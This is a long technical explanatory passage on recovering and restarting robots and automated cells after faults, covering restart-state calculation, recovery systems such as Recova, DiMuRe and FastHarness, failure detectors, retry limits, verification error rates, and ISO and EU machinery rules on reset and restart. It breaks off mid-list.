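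A *restart state* is a point in the control program from which work can resume without breaking any requirement on the order of operations. Bergagård and Fabian calculate these points before production starts, so the factory controller doesn't need the computing power to do it during a stoppage. They write the ordering requirements as forbidden combinations of operation states. If operation D must come before E, for example, E may not be executing or completed while D is unfinished. For each operation that could fail, they add every possible jump back, which resets that operation to "not started", either alone or together with any selection of the others. An algorithm then removes each jump that leads to a forbidden combination or to a state from which the product can no longer be finished.

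The running example has seven operations, A to G, carried out by three machines. Operation A comes first. One branch then continues with D and E in that order, while the other continues with B and then either C or G. Operation F needs both B and E to be complete. Seven operations allow 7 × 2⁶ = 448 jumps, of which 90 remain, some of them only in certain states.

The rules on order alone would let the controller repeat any operation any number of times, but this isn't possible with physical products. A robot can usually clamp a part again if no work on the part has started, but it typically can't apply glue a second time. Some operations also have to be repeated together. For example, refilling a vessel may require cleaning it first. Bergagård and Fabian add these restrictions on repetition to the calculation.

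One of their rules is that D must not be repeated once C or G has started. D could be the preparation of a part, with C and G as two ways of assembling it. If E fails before either C or G has started, the operator may reset D and E together and prepare the part again. If C has already started, D must stay completed, and the operator can reset E alone. The right restart point therefore depends on what the rest of the cell has done, even when the fault in E is the same.

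A designer can also change normal production to keep a convenient restart point available. Bergagård and Fabian do this for a failure in F, so that the operator can always reset D, E and F together. The calculation then makes C and G wait until F is complete. The cell becomes easier to restart but can do less in parallel, which could slow down every product even though only a few fail.

When a fault does occur, the operator has four things to do:

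1. Choose one of the restart states calculated for the failed operation.
2. Set the controller's record to that state.
3. Put the machines and the product into a matching physical state, ideally with instructions on how to get there.
4. Start production.

Between the second and third steps, the record is deliberately wrong because it describes a situation that the operator has yet to create. The stop must therefore stay latched until the physical work is finished. To make that work easier, the software can offer only restart states that require moving the fewest machines or that put them in their home positions. Without such guidance, operators may improvise, and Bonafilia, Carlsson and colleagues warn in *Robust Manual Control of a Manufacturing System using Supervisory Control Theory* that running operations by hand in arbitrary order can cause blockages or collisions that make automatic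 work hard or even impossible to resume.

Alves and Pena propose bringing the controller and plant back into matching states without first finding out what state either is in. They look for a fixed sequence of events that ends in the same known state from every possible starting point. This works whenever engineers can model the components so that such a sequence exists, and Alves and Pena show how to do so by adding recovery events. The method is a poor fit for a job like the tray because the known state is normally the initial one, and sending everything back to the start would mean a new tray of vials.

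There is encouraging but limited evidence that restart states help in practice. Bergagård and Fabian tried the approach in a laboratory cell with two six-axis robots. Bergagård also applied it to an industrial windscreen mounting station in his doctoral thesis, *On restart of automated manufacturing systems* (2015), and concluded that it would have improved the restarts after past stoppages. He based this conclusion on hindsight rather than a trial on new faults. The calculation could at first handle only systems of limited size, but Bergagård and Fabian (2014) report in *Calculating restart states using reset transitions* that they raised this limit.

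### Changing the world or the record

If the record and the machine disagree, an operator can correct either one. *Sequence Planner* (Dahl, Erös and colleagues, 2019) builds this choice into control software for a station where a robot and a person assemble truck engines. The person places bolts on a cover plate and confirms this on a smart watch. Either the robot or the person can then guide a powered tool to tighten the bolts.

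No sensor tracks the bolts, so the software keeps an estimate for each pair: empty, placed or tightened. It changes the estimate to "tightened" when the tool reaches its set torque. Restarting the control software can reset the estimate to "empty" even though the bolts are tight.

After a fault, Sequence Planner can first search for a new plan from the current state. If the robot has gone offline, for instance, a person may be able to tighten the bolts instead. If the search fails, the software can enter a restart mode that pauses automatic operations. The operator can then reset an operation, and the planner searches for a way back to a state in which that operation's precondition holds. The planner can use some movements only in this mode, such as returning a stationary robot from an unknown position to its last known one.

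Dahl and colleagues leave the operator to resolve any remaining mismatch between the recorded state and the physical world, either by changing the physical world, for example by putting a missing part in place, or by correcting the record. Changing the record takes less effort, but an error there can disable a protection. One of their safety rules forbids the robot to go to the bolt position while a placed bolt is waiting there and the tightening tool is not running, because the tool would hit the bolt. The rule relies on the recorded state, so if the operator enters "tightened" for a bolt that is only placed, the rule no longer applies and the robot can hit it. Checking the bolt again before saving the change would take a few seconds. Dahl and colleagues describe their experience with one station and give no figures on how often operators make such mistakes.

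In the tray case, the operator could change the world by fetching a twelfth vial, or correct the software's record by changing the count from 12 to 11. Correcting the count does not complete the order, because the goal still requires 12. Reducing the order to 11 changes the task. If software offers all three through the same editing screen, a technician could easily cut a ward's order while believing they were correcting the count.

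### System preconditions

The worked example covered the tray, the route and the cabinet but left out the robot itself. Bergagård and Fabian make a similar omission on purpose. Their physical states leave out the age of the machines and whether a fan in a control cabinet is running, which keeps the calculation manageable. Somebody has to check such things separately, and for the tray robot the list would look roughly like this:

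| System precondition | What to establish | How it could go wrong on the tray robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Every sensor that the remaining steps use delivers fresh and plausible data | The collision cracked the floor scanner's window, and the scanner misses a foot |
| Calibration | Cameras and joints are where the software takes them to be, and the robot's estimate of its own position is right | A bent camera mount makes the shelf look three centimetres too high |
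| Tool and payload | The gripper and its load match the controller's settings | Somebody has taken the tray away, and the arm still pushes upwards to carry its weight |
| Communications | The links to the stop system, the cabinet and the supervisor work in both directions | The robot reaches the ward, but the cabinet never receives the command to open |
| Software version | The program, map and settings are the ones for which the plan and the safety tests were made | Restarting the computer installed an update that had been waiting |
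| Supervision | Whoever is meant to watch the robot knows about the fault and can intervene | The remote operator's shift ended during the stop |

These conditions fit into the regression formula without any change. Every step that uses the camera requires valid calibration, and no step in the delivery makes the calibration valid. The formula therefore never removes this requirement, so the calibration must be valid now. The same is true of the other five conditions. If any of the six fails, a separate recovery action has to repair it, because continuing the task will not.

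It also makes sense to check the robot before using it to check the job, because a knocked camera can give a false reading of the tray. One way to do this is to point the camera at a marker whose position is known.

The continuation condition describes a single moment, but most system preconditions must hold until the cabinet door closes. For example, a radio link that works in the corridor may drop out in the lift. Some preconditions therefore need monitoring throughout the job, and others, such as a supervisor's presence, may limit how long a permission stays valid.

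### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Regression can return only facts that somebody has listed. The tray plan above doesn't require the arm to be out of the doorway before the door closes, so the door could shut on the gripper even if every condition in the table held. An engineer would probably notice this omission in testing. A missing rule that a certain drug must not be shaken is easier to overlook, because the vials would look intact after the collision.

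The method also assumes that a step changes only what its lists mention. The entry for the carry does not mention breaking vials, so the calculation treats intact vials as certain to stay intact, although the collision has just shown that the carry can break them. If the corridor is as crowded as before, the second half of the carry could break another vial, and the method cannot detect that risk without an estimate of it, which the lists do not contain.

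Restart states have the same limitation, though it is less obvious. Bergagård and Fabian attach restart states to stages of production rather than to particular faults, so they can claim that their method handles unforeseen errors. But the operator still has to put the machines and product into the matching physical state, and must judge whether a part that looks undamaged really is. If the fault has left a hairline crack in the part, the controller can restart in a valid state and finish a defective product.

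Robots that run on learned models pose a more basic problem, because these models come without the lists of what they need and what they change that the formula requires. Engineers can write the lists for whole steps instead. For example, they can require a full gripper and an open door before the step "place the tray" and leave the movements within that step to the model. This makes regression possible again and catches gross errors, such as trying to place a tray that is on the floor.

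But the model may still fail when all the listed facts are true, as it did in the *RESETTLE* run with the changed arm pose. Such a model must start from a situation it can handle, and the limits of what it can handle are hard to write down as facts. Recovery skills are meant to return the robot to such a situation.

Engineers can instead measure how often the model succeeds from similar starting situations, which turns the condition into a probability. If four steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently, the robot has about an 81% chance of finishing the job. Regression does not determine what probability is high enough for a tray of medicines, so a person has to set that threshold before the robot can use it.

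## Carrying out the recovery and checking that it worked

The continuation condition lists what must be true before the robot carries on, but not how to make it true. If the tray has slipped in the gripper, the robot could try to grip it again, but the attempt might tip the vials off.

### Choosing a method

The main ways to restore a precondition suit different kinds of fault:

| Method | When it fits | On the tray robot | When it doesn't help |
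|---|---|---|---|
| Observe again | A fact is unknown or the last reading is old | Look at the tray from a second angle | The camera itself is out of line |
| Regrasp | The object is whole and within reach, but the hold is wrong | Set the tray on a bench and grip it afresh | The gripper is worn and will slip again |
| Replan | Other steps can still reach the goal | Take another corridor | No route gets there in time |
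| Return to an earlier state | Nothing irreversible has happened since | Back away from the trolley | The vials have warmed or broken |
| Recalibrate | The parts work, but the software has their positions wrong | Measure the camera's position with a marker | The mount is loose and will move again |
| Replace a part | The part itself has failed | Fit a new scanner window | The fault lies elsewhere |
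| Ask a person | The robot lacks the skill, the information or the right to choose | Let a pharmacist judge the fallen vial | The answer comes after the deadline |

The robot usually observes again first, because this disturbs little and may show that no other repair is necessary. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot whose grip slips while it unscrews a vial's cap. They would have the robot keep the vial supported and limit any further load before gathering evidence. A new view, a gentle probing movement or a check of the quantity can then be more useful than another full attempt.

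They also argue that a recovery should change whatever caused the failure. After a missed grasp, the robot may need to try a different approach, and after a jam, it may need to withdraw in a controlled way and realign. If its camera has been knocked out of position, a robot that repeats the same grasp will probably miss in the same place.

Repairs to the robot can break conditions that held before. A technician who fits a new scanner window may nudge the scanner out of alignment, and a replacement gripper may weigh more than the controller's settings allow for. After such a repair, somebody has to check the whole continuation condition again, not only the item that failed.

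### When going back works

Returning a robot to an earlier pose restores only its joint positions. In the vial example from Gao and colleagues, the cap may have moved and its thread may be partly undone, and moving the arm back changes neither. Some actions have no useful rollback. If a laboratory robot mixes in the wrong reagent, restoring an earlier software version will not separate the liquids.

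Going back to an earlier state therefore works only if the robot can undo every relevant change since then. The tray robot can back out of a blocked corridor and put down a tray it has picked up, but it cannot mend a broken vial. Driving back also uses up more of the time that the vials may spend out of the cold, so it can restore one precondition while violating another.

Returning the arm is still useful when the objects have not moved and only the arm has drifted into an awkward pose. *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two such movements. The milder one returns the arm to the best-scoring of its most recent states. The stronger one returns it to a state from further back, in which it was touching nothing. Both are meant to put the learned model back in a situation it handles well, without training it further.

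Rolling the robot back to the end of the previous stage of its task can be too little for recovery. In simulation, *CARE* (2026) compares this rollback with explicit corrective actions and finds that rollback brings only a limited improvement. It can reduce the accumulated error, but the learned model still can't act correctly in the state that the failure left behind.

Gao and colleagues want the robot to verify its intended action and the preconditions before any irreversible step, while it can still correct a mistake. They also want it to record the identity of a sample, the measured quantity and whether a transfer is complete, and to keep this record outside the learned model's short-lived memory. After a fault, this record of what a person or machine verified can show that a transfer has already happened, which prevents the robot from repeating it.

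Not every fault is recoverable. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for recovery, counts a state as recoverable if the original instruction and success criterion still apply and some other policy (the model that chooses the robot's movements) could complete the task. For example, if the task is to deliver 12 vials and the tray holds 11 with no time to fetch another, the state is not recoverable, even if the ward could use the 11.

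### Three systems that attempt their own recovery

Three recent systems automate much of the recovery and checking. They differ in how they detect a fault, what they check afterwards and whether they ever call a person.

*Recova* uses one learned model for the task and another for recovery. Task models are trained mostly on successful runs, so they may be unable to recover when, for example, a ring being stacked catches on the tip of the peg. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the camera images and gives the recovery model an instruction to carry out, such as "push the stuck ring down". A program-writing agent first develops many of the repairs in a simulated copy of the workstation by causing failures and trying out corrections. When a person has to step in, their demonstration becomes training data.

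*DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a conventional robot program and keeps as much of it as possible. If an object has moved, the system first shifts the recorded grasping motion by the same distance. If that doesn't apply or fails, it calculates a new grasp from the object's measured shape, and after that it can call a learned grasping model. In the fullest version, a language model that can read images writes corrective code after the original program has ended.

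DiMuRe measures every movement in control steps and allows each job a fixed number of them. It begins to recover a grasp only if at least 250 steps remain, and it reserves 150 of those for finishing the task. Like the tray robot's deadline, these limits matter because even a perfect regrasp is useless if no time is left to deliver.

In *FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervises π0.5, a vision-language-action model that produces movements in short chunks. Several chunks may run without review at a stage of the task where the robot has repeatedly succeeded. Once GPT-6 Astra finds an error, it reviews every chunk until the fault is resolved.

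| | Recova | DiMuRe | FastHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers recovery | The monitor compares recent images with the starting scene every 10 seconds | A rule for the current phase fails, for example because the object no longer moves with the gripper | A review finds an error in the last movement or in the next one proposed |
| Limit | One attempt of up to 50 seconds | Three attempts per task for regaining a grasp, within the step budget | Eight chunks per attempt; after two failed local repairs, a return to an earlier subgoal if one is available |
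| Check before the task resumes | Images show a scene that is ready for another try | For a grasp, the object moves with the gripper and nothing else supports it | The reviewer confirms that the original fault is gone |
| When a human steps in | No trained skill fits, the attempt fails, or the task model is stuck in an undisturbed scene | The design has no call to a human | The design has no call to a human |

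The trigger in *Recova* is slow compared with a protective stop. The task model keeps moving the robot while the monitor examines the images, which takes a median of 4.5 seconds. If something goes wrong just after a check, the robot may keep working for about 15 seconds after the failure. That delay is tolerable when the robot is handling rings and mahjong tiles, but a robot near people would need a separate, much faster safeguard.

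When a robot goes back to an earlier point, FastHarness separates checking what progress remains from checking that the original fault is fixed. In one run, GPT-6 Astra detected that the next movement would drop the third of several rabbits outside their basket. After some local corrections, it selected an earlier subgoal, with two rabbits in the basket, and confirmed that both were still there. The problem with the third rabbit was still unsolved, so normal supervision resumed only after further corrections and a separate check of the original fault.

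### What the trials found

*Recova* reports 20 real-robot trials for each of four tasks: packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing a mahjong tile, and discarding one. The original task model succeeded in 23.8% of trials. Further training on data from the robots raised this to 77.5%, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the task model to fail less often. Adding the recovery skills produced only eight more successes in 80 trials, and part of that difference could be due to chance.

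In simulation, the whole system scored 78.8% on the LIBERO-Pro benchmark and 64.9% on MolmoSpaces. The strongest competitors, ASPIRE and RATs, in which language models write the robot's programs, scored 71.7% and 38.0%. Their scores come from earlier publications, not from new runs under the same conditions. Published scores for MolmoAct2, the kind of task model used here, are 33.5% and 36.0% without recovery, which suggests that the recovery programs help a lot. But a recovery program can take over after the task model has used up its allotted time, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

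The need for human help also fell. When the robots practised drawing a tile, a person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth, though these are few episodes and cover only one task. In a later 14-minute session with four robots, people still controlled the robots for 11% of their combined time.

Yi and colleagues tested 30 task programs in simulation while objects slipped, tipped over or moved. Across 801 cases, the original programs completed 58.7%. Reusing their motions and adding the prepared grasping skills raised this to 77.7% with the same step budget. Adding the language model and up to 400 extra steps raised it to 81.9%, but the average run took 19.6 seconds instead of 5.5.

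The 801 cases leave out 90 in which the object's intended location moved by only 6 centimetres. The original programs completed 79 of those, but only 67 with the prepared recovery methods switched on. When the location moved by 12 centimetres, the same methods raised the count from 49 to 77. Including all the cases barely changes the overall result (61.6%, 77.3% and 81.4%), so recovery clearly helped on balance. But because the original programs could mostly handle the small shift by themselves and intervening made the results worse, a recovery system also has to detect when intervention is unnecessary.

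Recovery did not always depend on a correct diagnosis. The system correctly named the first fault in 57 (35%) of the 161 runs in which Yi and colleagues could independently identify it. In another group of 57 runs, where the target object's state had changed, the system never gave the right diagnosis. It still responded to new measurements in 34 of those runs, and 28 of them succeeded. A robot that measures where an object is now can often grasp it without knowing why it moved. Not knowing the cause would be more worrying if the fault could recur, as with a loose camera mount.

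FastHarness has the highest success rate of the three, but apparently on the easiest tasks. Lin and colleagues ran four simulated tasks and completed 63 of 65 episodes, an average of 97.2% per task. The same pair of models with a review at every chunk scored 80% in another report, but that report had only five cases per task, so one failure shifts a task's score by 20 points. The four tasks also seem easier than most in their collection. On them, π0.5 alone averages about 32% and GPT-6 Astra alone 40%. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.9% and 22.5% for the same two models over 42 tasks from that collection.

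In eight episodes of a sorting task, FastHarness began 16 recoveries, and all 16 returned to normal execution. In another task, a simulated bottle slipped out of the gripper. Picking it up again took 50 control steps, or 2 seconds of movement, but the whole recovery took 8 minutes, including the time for reviews. That delay is acceptable in simulation, but the tray robot had only five minutes for both recovery and permission.

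### Failures that never trigger a recovery

The 16 successful recoveries cover only faults that FastHarness noticed. In one episode of folding clothes, GPT-6 Astra carried out 20 reviews and never began a recovery, but the episode failed with a score of 0.2. Lin and colleagues conclude that reviewing individual movements does not guarantee that the system will detect a failure of the whole task. A human on call would not have helped in this episode, because nothing would have prompted a call.

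*RESETTLE* shows seven failed runs in which its monitor never triggered. In one, the gripper was in an unsuitable pose for pulling a drawer and its motion became obstructed, but no recovery began. The monitor relies on a measure of disagreement, which can't distinguish correct from wrong behaviour when the behaviour is steady, so it may miss a robot that keeps pulling a drawer from the wrong angle.

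Researchers are developing dedicated failure detectors for vision-language-action models. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals and raises an alarm if either one does. The first estimates from the current images whether the run is failing. The second predicts what the scene will look like after the proposed movement and estimates the risk there.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing gives 0.5. On the simulated LIBERO-10 tasks, ReAP scored 0.770 with one robot model, OpenVLA, and 0.865 with another, π0. Its main advantage is early warning. With OpenVLA, the older detector FIPER was more accurate at 0.808, but its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run, compared with 33% for ReAP. (Both averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the very end.)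 For a tray that is starting to tilt, the earlier warning may be worth some extra false alarms.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates progress from the robot model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the estimate falls too far behind the pace of successful runs. The method reached an AUROC of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on real tasks, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. It needs only successful runs for training and adds little computation. After a stop, however, the robot is necessarily behind schedule, so somebody would have to adjust the expected pace before the alarm was meaningful again.

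Detectors can also lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. In the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the score for a version of the detector FAIL-Detect fell from 0.904 to 0.634 on tasks outside its training data. The score for SAFE-MLP, which learns from labelled failures as well as successes, fell only from 0.930 to 0.896. A high score therefore means little for a new job unless somebody has tested the detector on comparable work.

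*VLA-FAIL* (2026) looks for unusual internal features and for successive movement plans that contradict each other. The second signal targets erratic behaviour, so it is unlikely to help with the drawer. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in long manipulation tasks, judges that interventions triggered by a model's uncertainty are still immature, and the results above support this. These detectors are good enough to add a warning but not to replace the checks on specific preconditions, because an alarm that a run is probably failing does not identify what has to be restored.

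### How many attempts to allow

A failed recovery attempt takes time and may do damage, but it is also evidence about the fault. Suppose that a particular skill can never fix 20% of faults, and that each attempt on the other 80% succeeds 60% of the time, independently of earlier attempts. With these invented numbers, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 48% at the start to about 37% after one failure and 23% after two.

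All three attempts fail if the fault is beyond the skill, or if it is fixable and the skill is unlucky three times. The chance that the fault is beyond the skill is then

*0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4³) = 0.2 / 0.2512 ≈ 80%*

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the fault is beyond the skill | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 48% |
| 1 | 38% | 37% |
| 2 | 61% | 23% |
| 3 | 80% | 12% |

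The first attempt has a nearly even chance of success, while the fourth has about one chance in eight. If each attempt takes the tray robot a minute and might crack a vial, it should probably call the technician after the second failure. If a robot is handling a soft toy with no deadline, a fourth attempt may be fine. The right limit varies by skill, depending on the consequences of failure and how quickly help can arrive.

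Recovery attempts are rarely independent. If the robot repeats the same movement with the same camera error, it will almost certainly fail again, and the second failure gives little evidence about whether a different movement would work. Changing the method between attempts makes each one more informative. DiMuRe does this by moving from one kind of grasp to the next, but its limit of three covers the entire task and includes methods it skips because their preconditions don't hold. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that, because the order is fixed, DiMuRe may reach the limit before it tries a suitable skill.

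A limit on consecutive failures for each recovery can also miss a loop in which every recovery succeeds but the same fault keeps coming back. A robot could repeatedly drop a tray and pick it up without ever reaching three failures in a row. *Recova* avoids this by also counting interventions. After two consecutive interventions on the same task, a person demonstrates the whole task.

### Why a passed check is not proof

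Suppose a recovery truly works 80% of the time. The check afterwards passes 95% of good states and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 recoveries:

- 800 leave a good state, and 760 of them pass.
- 200 leave a bad state, and 20 of them pass.

Of the 780 resumptions that the check approves, 20 start from a bad state, or 1 in 39. That rate may be acceptable for stacking rings, but staff at a hospital with many deliveries a day would notice the bad starts. The rate depends on the recovery as well as the check. If the recovery worked only half the time, about 1 in every 10 or 11 resumptions that the same check approved would start from a bad state.

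The rates in this example are optimistic. A check with the same balanced accuracy as ReAP with OpenVLA might pass 77% of good states and 23% of bad ones, in which case about 1 in 14 approved resumptions would start from a bad state. This is only a rough comparison, because ReAP predicts whether a run will fail and does not check repairs.

Repeating a check until it passes makes it weaker. *Recova* checks the scene every 10 seconds during a recovery of up to 50 seconds and accepts the first pass, so a scene that stays bad has up to five chances to pass by mistake. If each check had a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad scene and the errors were independent, the scene would pass at least once in five checks about 41% of the time. The actual risk may be smaller, since similar images tend to produce similar verdicts, but *Recova* reports no error rates for this check. Requiring two passes in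 a row would make false passes rarer, and adding a second check by a different sensor would help more.

If two independent checks both had the error rates in the example, only about 1 approved resumption in 360 would start from a bad state. If both checks relied on the same camera and it had been knocked out of position, the rate could stay near 1 in 39. DiMuRe has this problem in a mild form, because it uses the same measurements to choose a recovery method and to verify the result. Yi and colleagues note that a hidden or wrongly identified object can cause errors in both steps. FastHarness uses GPT-6 Astra to guide the repair and then to check whether it worked, so the check could miss an error in how the model interpreted the task.

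Every check also measures something narrower than what the task needs. To test a grasp, DiMuRe compares how far the object and the tool have moved:

*e = | (c − c₀) − (p − p₀) |*

Here *c* is the object's current position, *p* is the tool's, and the zeros mark their positions at the start of the check. The tool must have moved more than 2.5 centimetres, and *e* must be below 3.5 centimetres. If the tool moves 3 centimetres and the object does not move, *e* is 3 centimetres, so an object that was never in the gripper passes this part of the test. The system therefore also checks the gripper's opening and looks for evidence that nothing else supports the object. Passing all these checks shows only that the robot is holding something, not that it is undamaged or that the job will succeed.

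The check is still worth making because it can reveal an empty gripper. But whoever approves the restart should know which facts the check has confirmed and which the robot still relies on without confirmation.

### What a recovery skill should declare

Engineers can settle many of these questions before a fault happens. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every robot software module, such as navigation or grasping, should come with a machine-readable contract. The recovery section lists the ways the module can fail and how serious each one is. It also specifies the state the module returns to, how often it may retry and what changes between attempts, how it stops safely, and when it hands over to a supervisor or a person.

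In one example, a grasping module, a slip is a passing fault and a collision is a critical one. The module returns the arm to its pose before the grasp, tries up to three times with a new pose each time, and then hands over to a human. The module's contract also covers how its recovery fits in with other modules. If the grasping module retries with more force after a failure, while the navigation module relies on the robot retreating, the two recoveries will conflict.

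The example has a weakness that follows from the limits of rollback. A pose before the grasp describes the arm but not the object, so a module could meet this part of its contract while the tray lies on the floor. A useful declaration would also include what the skill cannot undo and how often its check is wrong. For a skill that regrips a slipped tray, it might look like this, with invented values:

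| What to declare | Regripping a slipped tray |
|---|---|
| Faults it handles | The tray has shifted by up to 3 cm and all the vials are upright |
| What must hold first | Clear bench within reach, valid camera calibration, nobody near the arm |
| What it may change | The position of the tray and its vials |
| What it cannot undo | Broken glass and time out of the cold |
| Limit | Two attempts, the second with a different grip, and 90 seconds in total |
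| Check afterwards | Weight from the wrist sensor and a level tray from a second camera, with tested error rates for both |
| Safe stop | Leave the tray on the bench, or hold it level if it is already in the air |
| Handover | Call the technician after the second failure, or at once after a collision |

There is little evidence so far that declaring recovery behaviour prevents failures. Qin and colleagues tested whether contracts reconstructed from published interfaces could predict documented software faults. The contracts predicted 10 of 32 faults in one collection and 10 of 16 in another. The part of the contracts on recovery predicted none of the faults, including the two recovery faults in the second collection. The researchers call this part forward-looking and explain that recovery conflicts appear while a robot is running, so a check before deployment cannot detect them.

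The declaration must therefore be enforced while the robot works. A limit of two attempts is of little use if only the skill counts them, because a restart after a software crash could reset the count to zero.

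## Resetting and restarting: the machinery rules and what controllers allow

After the recovery passes its checks, the tray robot still can't move, because the latched stop blocks every motion command. Someone has to clear the stop, and then someone or something has to start the robot. Machinery rules separate these two steps so that a technician who presses a button to silence an alarm doesn't also set the arm moving while a colleague is still sweeping up glass within its reach.

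The separation gives a person who resets too early a second chance to notice the colleague. It helps less if the same person habitually presses one button straight after the other. The rules therefore also cover where the reset button is, what a person can see from it, and what must be working before the reset has any effect.

### What a reset requires

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, sets the basic conditions for a manual reset. The reset must be a deliberate action on a separate, hand-operated device. It may succeed only if all the safety functions and safeguards are working, and it must not itself cause motion.

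The operating instructions for a robot safety system, SICK's *sBot Stop* (2019), turn these conditions into requirements for the button. It has to be outside the hazardous area, at a point with a complete view of that area. The controller has to respond when the person lets go of the button, not when they press it:

*reset now = button pressed a moment ago AND button not pressed now AND all safeguards working*

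The controller resets only when the button changes from pressed to released, so a button that is stuck or taped down resets nothing. If the controller treated any pressed button as a reset, a taped button would clear every future stop as soon as the trigger disappeared, making the latch useless.

Where machines make it hard to provide a complete view of a large cell, ISO 13849-1 calls for a special reset procedure. A common one uses two buttons, one at the blind spot inside the cell and one outside, which a person must press in that order within a time limit. This prevents anyone from resetting the cell without first walking to the blind spot.

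The tray robot has a different problem, because its hazardous area moves with it and no fixed spot is always outside that area. A technician pressing a button on the robot's back is close enough to look under the tray but can't see the floor in front of the wheels, because the robot's body hides it. A button on a wall would usually be in a different corridor from the robot. A handheld unit might work, provided the technician actually walks round the robot before using it.

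Emergency stops have a stricter rule. Under ISO 13850, a person must release the emergency stop by hand at the device used to trigger it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The European Union's new law on machine safety, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has nearly the same provision, under which disengaging the device "shall not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting". If a nurse has pressed the emergency stop on the tray robot, someone therefore has to go to the robot to release it, where they can at least see the scene.

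ISO 10218 contains the detailed provisions for factory robots. Part 2 of the current edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers complete robot applications and cells. One clause covers reset and the start and restart interlocks, which prevent a machine from starting until someone has reset it. Another covers safeguarding against unexpected restart, and an annex covers how to implement the interlocks. Part 2 relies on ISO 13849-1, ISO 13850 and ISO 14118, the standard on unexpected start-up, for the underlying requirements. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a technical article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, says the provisions on interlocks and reset are among those that changed from the 2011 edition.

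The new edition also sets a default reliability level for each safety function, on the ISO 13849-1 scale from *a* to *e*. IBF Solutions gives level *d* for a protective stop, which means a probability of dangerous failure between one in 10 million and one in a million per hour. The emergency stop needs only level *c*, which allows up to three in a million. The protective stop has the stricter level because it is needed more often. If a light curtain triggers it, for example, it has to work every time somebody walks through the curtain. European law treats the emergency stop as a backup to the other safeguards and forbids using it as a substitute for them.

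Part 2 would not bind the designers of the tray robot. It excludes service robots in places open to the public, and it doesn't cover the mobility hazards of an arm mounted on a mobile platform. The designers can still use its reset provisions, but they would have to make their own case that these are enough in a corridor full of visitors.

### When a machine may restart by itself

Ding and colleagues required a manual reset in their humanoid cell because, as they read them, the machinery standards ban automatic restart. That is the right rule for their light curtain. As a general statement it is too broad, since both the standards and the law allow automatic restart under some conditions:

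| What stopped the machine | What has to happen before it moves |
|---|---|
| Somebody pressed the emergency stop | A person releases the button by hand, then resets and restarts |
| A protective device that a person can walk past unseen | A person resets from outside, after looking |
| A protective device that covers the whole danger zone | The machine may restart by itself if the risk assessment supports it |
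| A change of operating mode, such as from automatic to manual | A valid reset comes first |
| A lost power supply or network connection | Its return must not cause an unexpected start |

The third row matters most for robots that share space with people. SICK lists restart after a protective stop as automated or manual, depending on the robot and the risk assessment, but restart after an emergency stop as manual only. If a scanner covers every place where a person could stand within reach of the arm, a clear scan is good evidence that the person has left. The scan does not show the state of the workpiece, so automatic restart also requires that the stop left the job undisturbed.

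Driverless trucks depend on this exception because otherwise someone would have to restart them every time they stopped for a person or an obstacle. ISO 3691-4, the standard for such trucks, allows them to set off again automatically once their path is clear. Builders add a short delay, commonly about two seconds, so that the truck doesn't move towards someone who has just stepped aside. If someone has pressed the truck's emergency stop, a person must still press a button before it can move again.

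This works well when the truck has stopped short of an obstacle. If the tray robot waits for a trolley to move and then drives on, its tray is still level and nothing needs restoring. But after a collision, the same rule would restart the robot as soon as the trolley had rolled away, before anyone had checked the tray or the floor. A sensible design would let the robot restart by itself only after stops without contact. A touched bumper or a sudden force on the arm would trigger a latched stop.

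### European law on starting and restarting

The Machinery Regulation is the best official text on these questions, although most of it does not apply until 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. A 2026 document of the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that date, and the Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change the date. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, says the amendment moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's general AI law into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, and EUROGIP says the existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

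Under the European Union's text, it must be possible to start a machine, or restart it after a stoppage, "whatever the cause", only by a voluntary action on a control provided for that purpose. However, a machine in automatic mode may start or restart without anyone intervening if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation.

Most autonomous robots would use the lenient half, so the main question is whether a restart could be hazardous. The manufacturer must assess this risk before selling the machine. The assessment is manageable for a palletising arm behind a fence, because the arm repeats the same movements after a restart. It is much harder for a robot whose next movement depends on a learned model and what the camera shows after a collision. The Regulation prohibits machines with such "self-evolving" behaviour from acting beyond their defined task and movement space, which limits the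 damage but doesn't make the first movement after a restart predictable.

The Regulation also requires that the operator be able to make sure, from each control position, that nobody is in the danger zone. Failing that, the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal, and the people exposed must have time to leave or prevent the start. A technician standing next to the tray robot can meet the first condition, but a fleet server in the basement cannot, so a restart from there would depend on the robot's sensors or on a warning. A warning, however long, is useless to somebody who is unconscious or trapped, like the pedestrian under the Cruise car.

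Two other provisions matter during the recovery itself. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. A remote operator therefore can't start the robot while the technician is working at its local panel, though either can stop it. And if a technician has to move the arm with a safeguard disabled, for instance to free a jammed tray, the selected mode must meet four conditions:

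- It disables all other modes.
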